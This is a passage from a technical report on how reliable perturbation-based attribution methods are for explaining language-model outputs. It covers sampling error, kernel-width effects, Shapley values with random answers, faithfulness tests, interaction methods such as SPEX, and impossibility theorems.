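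$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2} + \frac{s^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The error in the difference between two words' scores is about 1.4 times as large as the error in one word's score. The table uses $s = 0.2$ and shows how often a single run would rank two words in the wrong order.

| Perturbations | Standard error of one score | Wrong order, true scores 0.1 apart | Wrong order, true scores 0.02 apart |
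|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.071 | 16% | 42% |
| 64 | 0.050 | 8% | 39% |
| 128 | 0.035 | 2% | 34% |
| 256 | 0.025 | 0.2% | 29% |

128 perturbations are usually enough to separate words 0.1 apart. For words 0.02 apart, even 256 do little better than chance, and it would take about 3,200 to make the gap twice its standard error.

The formula underestimates the error when there are few masks per word. With 20 words and 32 masks, the error would be nearly twice as large as the formula gives. Locality weights usually increase the error further, because masks with low weights have little effect. A common approximation for the effective number of masks is $(\sum w_j)^2 / \sum w_j^2$. In the "Make it snow" example, the seven prompts have weights between 0.08 and 1, and together they count as fewer than five equally weighted prompts.

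### Error from random answers

Part of $s$ comes from the surrogate, because a linear model can't reproduce every effect of the deletions. The rest comes from the generator's randomness, and averaging $K$ answers per mask reduces only this part:

$$s^2 = a^2 + \frac{g^2}{K}$$

Here $a$ is the spread due to the imperfect linear fit and $g$ is the spread of scores for the same altered prompt. If $a$ is 0.12 and $g$ is 0.16, then $s$ is 0.2 with one answer per mask.

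| Masks | Answers per mask | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.032 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 0.025 |

With a fixed budget, trying new masks is better than repeating old ones, because a new mask reduces both kinds of error. Even an unlimited number of answers for the same 64 masks would only reduce the standard error to 0.03. The exception is a prompt short enough for the program to use every mask. A six-word prompt has only 64 possible masks, so using each one once removes the error from sampling masks and leaves a standard error of 0.04. Four answers per mask would halve that error.

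Using more masks doesn't correct for an unusual answer to the original prompt, because gSMILE measures every distance from that one answer and all the distances change with it. The remedy is to generate several answers to the original prompt and average the distances from them.

### How the kernel width can hide a feature

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that LIME can go wrong even with unlimited samples. The paper covers the version of LIME for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into bins, usually four that each hold a quarter of the data. The surrogate's inputs record only whether a sampled value lies in the same bin as the original value.

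For a linear model, they derived the value that each coefficient approaches as the number of samples grows. This value is the model's slope for that feature multiplied by the difference between the average sampled value inside the bin and the average outside it, with both averages using the locality weights. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. But the difference between the averages can also be zero, in which case a feature that the model uses disappears from the explanation.

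The locality weights make this possible by shifting the centre of the samples from the data's mean, $\mu$, towards the original value, $\xi$. If the centre lands on the midpoint of the bin, $m$, the averages inside and outside are equal. This happens when the width $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu^2 = \tau^2\,\frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the data and the weight is $\exp(-d^2/2\nu^2)$ at distance $d$. For example, take a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an original value of 0.5. The bin runs from 0 to 0.67, so its midpoint is 0.34, and the coefficient vanishes at a width of about 0.69.

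Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight features that the model didn't use. At a width of 1, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero apart from sampling noise. That noise was small with 10,000 samples per run, so a user who repeated the analysis would keep getting the same wrong answer.

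LIME's actual code for tables instead calculates the weights from the number of features whose bin has changed. In the follow-up *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that the width then has no effect on the coefficients LIME gives for a linear model, but the number of bins can cause the same cancellation. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the original value is near the middle, four bins give it a clearly non-zero coefficient. With five bins, the value falls in the central bin, the bins on either side balance out, and the coefficient is zero. For a non-linear model of wine data, however, changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient.

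Text has no bins, and in the "good film overall" example the kernel width made no difference because the effects of the words added up. The width matters when words interact, because a wide kernel also gives weight to prompts with most of their words missing. The coefficient that changed sign in Mardaoui and Garreau's example was for the word "came". It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes LIME's default of 0.25.

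Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the coefficients for text converge as the number of masks grows. The number of masks their guarantee requires is too large to use in practice, because it contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default width. But in 100 runs on a 35-word review, with 5,000 masks each, the coefficients clustered around the values that the theory predicts.

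A user of gSMILE can refit the stored distances at several kernel widths without generating new answers. If a word's score changes sign between widths, its effect depends on how many other words are missing, which a score at a single width would not show.

### Repairs for unstable explanations

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the random seed, so the program draws the same masks every time. This doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it hides how much they depend on which masks are drawn. A deterministic version by Zafar and Khan replaces the random samples with groups of similar training examples. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, warn that this version may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce. It also needs a set of examples comparable to the input, which chatbot users rarely have.

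Visani and colleagues prefer to measure the instability. They run LIME several times and calculate two indices:

- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If one run selects "meaning", "life" and "what", and another selects "meaning", "life" and "is", they share two out of three, or 67%. (The Jaccard index would be 50%.)
- The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether the runs give the same feature similar coefficients.

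These indices detect instability but don't reduce it. They also can't detect a feature hidden by the kernel width, because that feature is missing from every run. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses the indices to look for the most stable explanation with an acceptable R². The R² requirement is needed because a very wide kernel can give stable scores that are no longer local.

S-LIME's extra samples directly reduce the error from random masks, but *GLIME* notes that they greatly increase computing time. Separating two words with nearly equal scores would take thousands of generations, and knowing their order would rarely justify that many. *Green LIME* (2025) draws on experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative samples in advance.

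BayLIME and BayesLIME, both from 2020, use Bayesian regression. BayLIME can combine the sampled results with a prior estimate of each coefficient, such as one from another explanation method. If the samples give a word a score of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07, and the prior estimate is 0 with the same uncertainty, the combined score is 0.1. Its variation between runs falls from 0.07 to 0.035, whether the prior is right or wrong.

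BayesLIME instead reports an interval for each coefficient. With 32 equally weighted masks and $s = 0.2$, a 95% interval would extend about 0.14 on either side of the score. Such intervals would help readers of gSMILE's heatmaps see which differences in colour might be due to chance. But each interval is only for the surrogate's coefficient at the chosen width and with the chosen output score, so it doesn't account for the possibility that these choices were bad.

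In *GLIME*'s tests on 100 photographs, two LIME runs had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.4 for the 20 most important patches, even with more than 2,000 masks. *GLIME* attributes this instability to LIME's default width of 0.25 for images. For an image with 20 patches, about 2 in 100,000 random masks keep all the patches or all but one, and switching off a single patch lowers a mask's weight to about $10^{-7}$. When nearly all the weights are tiny, the penalty in LIME's regression that pulls the coefficients towards zero outweighs the data.

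GLIME makes explanations more stable by building LIME's weights into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives all masks equal weight. As the number of samples grows, it converges to the same explanation as LIME, but it needs far fewer samples. The number of samples proven to be enough grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for this version and with $e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME. Another version adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of removing patches. In the tests, both versions were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

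For the version that removes patches, this stability is suspicious. At a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999. For an image with 50 patches, the chance that any of 400 masks would remove a patch is about 0.2%. If the program followed the formula, it would nearly always have queried the unaltered image 400 times and given every patch the same score. Breaking ties in a fixed order would then produce the same top 20 in every run, but that ranking would contain no information about the classifier. A width of 1 avoids this problem because it keeps each patch with a probability of 0.73.

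The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists further variants, including BMB-LIME, which models uncertainty and local non-linearity, and G-LIME, which uses global priors. The repairs above were tested mainly on prediction models, such as credit scoring and image classification. As far as masks are concerned, the repairs should also work for generated text, because the regression is the same. But none was designed for a black box that gives a different answer each time.

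### Shapley values when the answers are random

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined what such randomness does to Shapley values. The appeal of Shapley values is that they satisfy several principles, but the proofs assume that each combination of inputs has one fixed output. With two words $a$ and $b$, the scores are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12[v(a) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(ab) - v(b)]$$

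$$\phi_b = \tfrac12[v(b) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(ab) - v(a)]$$

Adding the scores cancels $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ and leaves $v(ab) - v(\emptyset)$. If the program queries the model again each time a term appears, $v(a)$ might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.7 in the second. The sum is then off by 0.05.

The table shows which principles still hold in four variants. The call counts are for a ten-part prompt and are based on the paper's formulas.

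| Variant | Scores add up | Equal contributors get equal scores | Parts with no effect get zero | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer for each term | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Shapley within a sliding window of three parts | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Storing the answers satisfies all three principles with a tenth of the calls, but it keeps only one random answer per combination, so a second run with new answers would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that storing answers can make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers per combination takes several times as many calls but reduces the noise, and storing the averages would also make the scores add up.

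The last two principles are also weaker than they sound, because they apply only if the recorded outputs are exactly equal. Even if "please" has no effect on the probability of any answer, the sampled answers with and without it will differ by chance, so "please" will usually get a nonzero score in all four variants.

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to suggest a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. They scored each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full list, then compared the other variants with the first one in the table. The version with stored answers agreed with it most consistently, followed by the sliding window and then leave-one-out, whose agreement varied considerably. The first variant is itself random, so even a second run of it would not have matched perfectly.

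### When the scoring tool causes the variation

A scoring tool can add errors that repeated runs would not reveal. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, study how to divide credit among the web pages behind an AI search engine's answer. One approach is to generate answers from different sets of pages and have a language model score each answer from 0 to 1. In their example, two answers both stated that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs. The judging model gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs.

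The answer that scored 0.3 came from four relevant pages, and the one that scored 1.0 came from the same kind of set plus an irrelevant page. A leave-one-out test on the larger set would credit the irrelevant page with 0.7. Shapley values reduce this error by averaging over many sets. With six pages in total, this comparison has a weight of 1/30 and would add only about 0.02 to the page's score.

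Patel and colleagues avoid judging whole answers. Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model split the original answer into key points and rate how well each page supports each point. The value of a set of pages $I$ is then

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the support that page $i$ gives to point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of the point. After that, the Shapley values follow by exact arithmetic, without any sampling. On one set of questions, the top-ranked pages had a Jaccard index of 0.88 with the pages that people had marked as relevant. The method used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed.

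The ratings still depend on how the language model splits the answer and on the order of the pages. When the researchers left out a step that merges repetitive key points, the average Jaccard index rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on one dataset and fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on two others. In a test with 30 questions, putting the relevant pages first raised the index by 0.12 compared with a random order. MaxShapley also never generates a new answer with a page removed, so its scores describe how well a page supports the existing answer, not how the answer would change without that page.

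### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues popularised the term "disagreement problem" for cases where two methods explain the same output differently. They checked whether explanations had the same top features, with the same rank and sign. Before comparing two methods, one should compare repeated runs of each method. If two runs of LIME have a Jaccard index of 0.4, an index of 0.4 between LIME and another method is no evidence that the methods differ.

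How well two methods agree also depends on how agreement is measured. Patel and colleagues found that several methods gave tiny scores to irrelevant pages, which made the order at the bottom of the ranking almost arbitrary. Setting scores below 0.05 to zero raised the rank correlation between two methods by up to 0.11 but hardly changed which pages were at the top.

Some disagreement remains even with unlimited samples, because the methods calculate different quantities. Garreau and von Luxburg give the formulas for LIME and KernelSHAP on the same linear model. The table applies these formulas to a feature with a slope of 1 and values spread evenly between −10 and 10.

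| Value of the feature | KernelSHAP | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

KernelSHAP compares the feature's value with its average, which is 0. LIME compares the average of the value's bin with the averages of the other bins. Both calculations are correct, but the reported importance of a value of 0.5 can range from 0 to 3.3.

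Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ for a similar reason. When the output needs two parts together, as in the "not bad" example, Shapley values give each part 0.5. Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out gives each part 1, because removing either one destroys the whole output. When sources are redundant, like the two merger sentences, leave-one-out gives them too little credit. If two pages support a key point with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, their leave-one-out scores are 0.3 and 0, while their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. Leave-one-out is the right choice for deciding whether to delete one page, and Shapley values are better suited to dividing a payment.

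Explanations of text generators can also disagree because they explain different output scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the scores for single tokens, the probability of the whole answer and the correctness of the answer as possible scores to explain.

A language model's explanations of its own answers can also disagree with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one product in two shops. The models gave each attribute a score and named changes that would reverse the decision. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama 3.1, the changes often involved attributes with low scores. The scores and changes agreed more for Claude 4.6.

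Low agreement here need not mean that either explanation is wrong. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to its score for a matching title, 0.3 for a matching brand and 0.2 for a matching price, and accepts two records as the same product at 0.45 or above. If all three match, the title has the highest attribution, but changing it alone lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, so the decision stays the same. High agreement can also be misleading, because the two explanations may not be independent. They were not for one model, whose output described choosing what to change by starting with the attribute it had scored highest.

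Different methods should sometimes agree. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's score for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over that patch, although integrated gradients require access to the model's internals. If the two differ greatly on such a model, there may be too few samples or a mistake in the code. But agreement between two black-box methods is weaker evidence when they use the same deletions and scoring tool, because a broken prompt or a bad score will distort both explanations. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the related problem that attribution methods can favor certain words and positions.

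## Do the scores show what the model relied on?

Suppose a user gives a model a short passage saying that NASA's Cassini probe left for Saturn in 1997, then asks when the probe was launched. The model answers "1997", and an attribution method gives its highest score to "1997" in the passage. A reader could draw three different conclusions from that score.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
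| The answer changes when this word changes | Answers to prompts in which the word is different or missing |
| The model used this word | Signs that the date came from the passage and not from the model's memory |
| The model found the sentence about the launch and then copied the year | Evidence about the steps between the prompt and the answer |

Perturbation methods measure how the answer changes, which is not enough to support the other two conclusions. The model may take the date from the passage but still answer "1997" without it, because it also learned the date in training. Deleting a word may also change the answer only because it breaks the sentence.

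### The usual tests

Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the prompt and checking whether the output changes as the scores predict. This is more direct than gSMILE's correlation with benchmark results. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses four such tests. In the definitions below, $f$ is the output score, such as the probability of the original answer, $x$ is the full prompt, and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring words.

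- **Deletion:** remove the words one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and average the drop in $f$ over all the steps. Higher is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove only the top words and measure the drop, $f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)$. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the top words and measure the drop, $f(x) - f(T_k)$. Lower is better.
- **Infidelity:** alter the prompt at random, use the attribution to predict the drop, and average the squared errors of the predictions. Lower is better.

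Suppose a model answers "fromage" to the prompt "Translate cheese into French". The table shows made-up probabilities of that answer when words are removed from the prompt. The probability is 0 whenever "cheese" is removed.

| Prompt | Probability of "fromage" |
|---|---|
| Translate cheese into French | 0.90 |
| Translate cheese French | 0.90 |
| cheese into French | 0.85 |
| cheese French | 0.70 |
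| Translate cheese into | 0.20 |
| cheese | 0.10 |

Explanation A gives "cheese" 0.6, "French" 0.2, "Translate" 0.1 and "into" 0. Explanation B gives "Translate" 0.6, "into" 0.2, "French" 0.1 and "cheese" 0. The next table uses each explanation's top two words for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the four single-word deletions for infidelity.

| Test | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
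| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Explanation A does best on every test, as it should. But it still underestimates the effect of "French": its score predicts a drop of 0.2 when that word is missing, and the actual drop is 0.7.

### Testing deletions with more deletions

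These tests are partly circular when the explanation also comes from deleting words. Leave-one-out would give the four words in the example scores of 0.05, 0.9, 0 and 0.7, which are the same drops that the infidelity test measures, so its infidelity would be zero. LIME has a similar advantage if the test removes random sets of words, because LIME chooses its coefficients to minimise a weighted version of the same squared error.

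A test can also penalise a method for doing badly at something it was not designed to do. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as R² on random masks, which this report calls surrogate fidelity. On this measure, Shapley values can score below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Suppose the output is 1 when all ten words of a prompt are present and 0 otherwise. Each word gets a Shapley value of 0.1, so the scores predict an output of 0.5 when five words are missing, although the actual output is 0. The Shapley values still divide the credit for the full prompt, which is what they were designed to do.

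The explanation and the test can also share a fault. If deleting "the" leaves a broken sentence that the model refuses to answer, a deletion-based method will give "the" a high score, and a deletion test will confirm that score.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by testing the scores differently from how they produced them. For example, they can delete words to produce the scores and replace words to test them, or they can score the model's output differently in the test, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did in some of their MExGen evaluations. Even a circular test can expose a bad explanation. If removing the top-ranked words doesn't change the answer, either the ranking is wrong or something else in the prompt or the model can take their place.

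### Answers from memory

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that perturbation tests are unreliable for language models, because a model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. They cite models that still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, and models that answer questions without the necessary information. Their paper is about explanations that models write for their own answers, but researchers use the same tests for heatmaps.

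The paper also contains a reply to this objection. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, but the answer stays the same without them, that is evidence against the explanation. The tests therefore still measure whether the answer depends on the input. If the model answers "1997" with or without the Cassini passage, a low score for the passage is a correct measure of how much the answer depends on it.

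The low score can't show that the model ignored the passage when it was there. Changing the date is a better test than deleting it. If the passage says 1995 and the model answers "1995", the model takes the date from the passage when it can and uses its memory otherwise. If it still answers "1997", it probably relies on its memory even when the passage gives a date. This test is also imperfect, because a model may handle a passage that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it.

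### When words work together

In the Cassini example, either the passage or the model's memory can supply the answer. The same is true of two interchangeable parts of a prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues connect the tests to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified earlier, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Attributions with one score per word also rely on this assumption.

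The table shows three simple rules for how an output could depend on two words, starting with the one from the "not bad" example. The additive scores come from an unweighted linear fit to all four masks. The interaction is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither.

| Rule | Output with both, one, neither | Change when one of the two is removed | Additive scores | R² | Interaction |
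|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are needed | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | +1 |
| Either word suffices | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Exactly one must be present | 0, 1, 0 | +1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −2 |

The scores and the R² are identical for the first two rules, although the model behaves in opposite ways when one word is missing. Only the surrogate's constant differs (−0.25 if both words are needed and 0.25 if either suffices), and a heatmap doesn't show the constant. So a user who sees two equally dark words can't tell whether deleting one would change the answer or make no difference.

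When the output requires exactly one of the two words to be present, both scores are zero, which wrongly suggests that neither word matters. The user can at least see from the R² of 0 that the surrogate explains none of the variation in the output. Kang and colleagues give a realistic example, the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing "never" turns the praise into criticism. If the output measures how negative the review sounds, it is high when exactly one of "never" and "fails" is present and low when both or neither are present.

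Often, either of two parts of a prompt is enough because one repeats the other. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests attribution methods on open models such as GPT-2, OPT and Mistral by repeating instructions in the prompt without adding information. It treats a lower "duplicate split" score as better because it indicates that the method suppresses the redundant content. But if a prompt contains "Answer in French" twice and either copy is enough, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, so a lower score is not always better.

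### Estimating interactions

The direct solution is to score combinations of words as well as single words, but even a 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues developed SPEX, a method that relies on the observation that only a few of these combinations usually matter.

SPEX writes the output as a Fourier transform, which here means a sum of terms that are each positive or negative depending on which words the mask keeps:

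$$f(K) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap K|}\,F(T)$$

$K$ is the set of words kept, and the sum covers every possible set of words $T$. A term has a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the words in $T$ and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output depends on whether that number is even or odd. For two words, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction in the table above, so it is +0.25 if both words are needed, −0.25 if either suffices and −0.5 if exactly one must be present. The "exactly one" rule, which the additive scores could not capture, needs only this coefficient and a constant.

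SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Choose masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in groups. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the queries with certain words switched from kept to removed and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of the words in its set, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, so that it can identify the set despite some noise.
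3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave a single large coefficient in other groups, and continue until nothing new appears.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on reading-comprehension questions with Llama-3.2-3B and on film reviews with a small classifier. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for 10,000 random masks up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score. It also found more of the sets of sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question than other interaction methods did, although agreement with people's markings is a test of plausibility.

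Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction only shows that the combination of words pushed the model away from the correct answer. Telling the same story with a lorry and a button would test whether the familiar wording was responsible.

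SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 parts, which is too many for most users of a commercial model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter together, some of the pairs among them usually matter too. On 20 examples from each of two tasks, dropping one word from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. The tasks used a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, so the results are only indirect evidence about text generators.

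ProxySPEX queries the model with randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests, which included questions answered by Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs 15% to 25% better than the Lasso, the additive regression that ContextCite uses. When the researchers removed the parts of the input that each method ranked as most influential, the output changed over 20% more for ProxySPEX.

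These results show that additive scores don't capture part of how language models respond to missing text, but finding interactions takes many queries. At the largest query budget tested, an input with 64 sentences needed 3,072 queries, and one with 256 words needed 16,384. For text generation, both methods also need token probabilities. A list of 200 interactions is hard to read, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through them by hand can be slow.

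### What the impossibility theorems rule out

More queries would not solve every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods cannot reliably answer simple questions about a model even if someone calculates the scores exactly. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs.
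- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions. The theorems also assume that features vary continuously, that some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those a reasonably sized neural network can represent.

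The proof works because a complete method's scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input as well as near it. Suppose a bank's model uses only income. An applicant's approval probability is 0.5 and the average over all applicants is 0.3, so completeness fixes the score for income at 0.2. A slightly higher income could raise this applicant's probability in one such model and lower it in another, with the outputs for people with very different incomes keeping the average at 0.3 in both. Income gets the same score in both models, so the applicant can't learn from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

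Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can construct such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem states that

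$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves a sum of exactly 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than random guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests scored individual pixels, which is hard because one pixel rarely affects the output much.

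The main theorem does not cover LIME because, as the paper's appendix states, LIME is not complete and linear. gSMILE isn't complete either, since its surrogate does not have to match the measured distance for the original prompt. The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word in a mask has only two possible values, present or absent.

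LIME and gSMILE can still fail for a similar reason. As the table of two-word rules shows, an unweighted fit can give the same scores to models that react in opposite ways to a deletion, and so can Shapley values. Locality weights reduce the problem by giving more influence to prompts with only one word missing. With strong enough weights, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. But leave-one-out gives no credit to interchangeable parts, such as the two merger sentences.

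Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. For example, a user may want to know whether changing a feature within a certain range ever noticeably changes the output. If at least a tenth of the range would reveal such a change, 22 random queries will find it with 90% probability, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.9$. If there is a change to find, a limit on how fast the output can vary guarantees that some region of the range reveals it. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries.

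The same approach works well for a specific question about a prompt. A lawyer who wants to know whether a clause affects a model's answer can ask 20 times with the clause and 20 times without it, then compare the answers, with no need for a surrogate. This is less helpful if the lawyer doesn't know which of 200 clauses to suspect. Attribution could then help choose which clauses to test.

### Planted sentences

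Another way to test an explanation is to add irrelevant text to the prompt, which should receive a low score. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, did this for FeatureSHAP, a version of TokenSHAP that scores meaningful parts of a prompt, such as a requirement or a line of code. They inserted irrelevant sentences into programming prompts and measured what share of the total score those sentences received. Some were nonsense, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and others came from a different programming task. They ran the test on GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

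| Method | Average share, nonsense sentences | Average share, sentences from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010 to 0.049 | 0.009 to 0.035 |
| Random scores | 0.161 to 0.194 | 0.146 to 0.190 |
| GPT-5-mini's own ratings | Not tested | 0.014 to 0.031 |

FeatureSHAP did far better than random scores, and it gave the planted sentence a score of exactly zero in at least half of the cases. But GPT-5-mini gave that sentence a lower average score than FeatureSHAP did in three of the eight comparisons. GPT-5-mini was given the prompt and the output and rated how important each part looked, without testing what happened when a part was missing. The test therefore doesn't distinguish well between measuring a model's behaviour and recognising text that looks out of place.

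How the researchers chose cases also makes the test easier. To be sure that a planted sentence was irrelevant, they kept only prompts whose output was identical with and without it. Leave-one-out would give the planted sentence a score of exactly zero in every such case, so the "known answer" is the result of a deletion test. For code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, only 127 of 1,140 tasks remained when the planted sentences were nonsense, and 54 when they came from other tasks, partly because the researchers also excluded prompts with more than 12 parts.

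Vitale and colleagues accept that a low score for irrelevant text is necessary but not sufficient. A method could give every planted sentence a low score and still rank the relevant parts in the wrong order. Planting text that does change the output tests whether a method gives high scores to text that matters. ContextCite did well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions that took over a model's response, but those instructions worked on their own. A harder test would plant two sentences that are both needed, or two that can replace each other, because additive scores are misleading in those cases.

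### A comparison on six small models

Few studies run several attribution methods on the same generated text. In May 2026, Shilpika and colleagues compared their own probabilistic score with LIME, two gradient-based methods, occlusion (which masks one token or group of tokens at a time) and ReAgent (which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives). They used seven prompts and six language models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

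Their score for a token compares the probability of the original response $r$ with its average probability when any token could be in that position:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid p_{-i})\,P(r \mid p_{i \to v})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $p_{-i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ left open, and $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in that position. The method weights each replacement by the model's own probability for it, so likely replacements count more than absurd ones. This avoids broken sentences, and the user has no settings to choose.

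However, the original token is one of the candidates, so the score measures how much information the token adds to the rest of the prompt, not how much the response depends on it. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 95% certain, the average is 0.76 and the score is $\log(0.8/0.76)$, or 0.05. If the original token is only 5% likely, the score is 3.0. Replacing the token reduces the response's probability to 0 in both cases, but the score is much lower when the token is predictable.

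The researchers applied the four tests described above and report that their score performed better than the other methods, or close to them, "in most cases". The paper presents the results as charts for individual prompts and models, without an overall average, so the size of any advantage is hard to judge. The deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, which may favour methods that also use replacements. ReAgent didn't run on the Llama model. With seven prompts and such small models, the comparison is too limited to rank the methods for current text generators. The probabilistic score also takes too much computation for routine use, since it tries every token in the model's vocabulary at every position.

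In one example, a score led to a useful experiment. A Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters gave a garbled answer to the Cassini question. The label "Passage" introduced the text, and the first step was to look at its second half, which had a negative score and where the model preferred the token "entence". The researchers noted that this could be a fragment of "Sentence". When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. The score suggested what to change, and the new query provided the evidence that the label mattered.

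### Influence through reasoning steps

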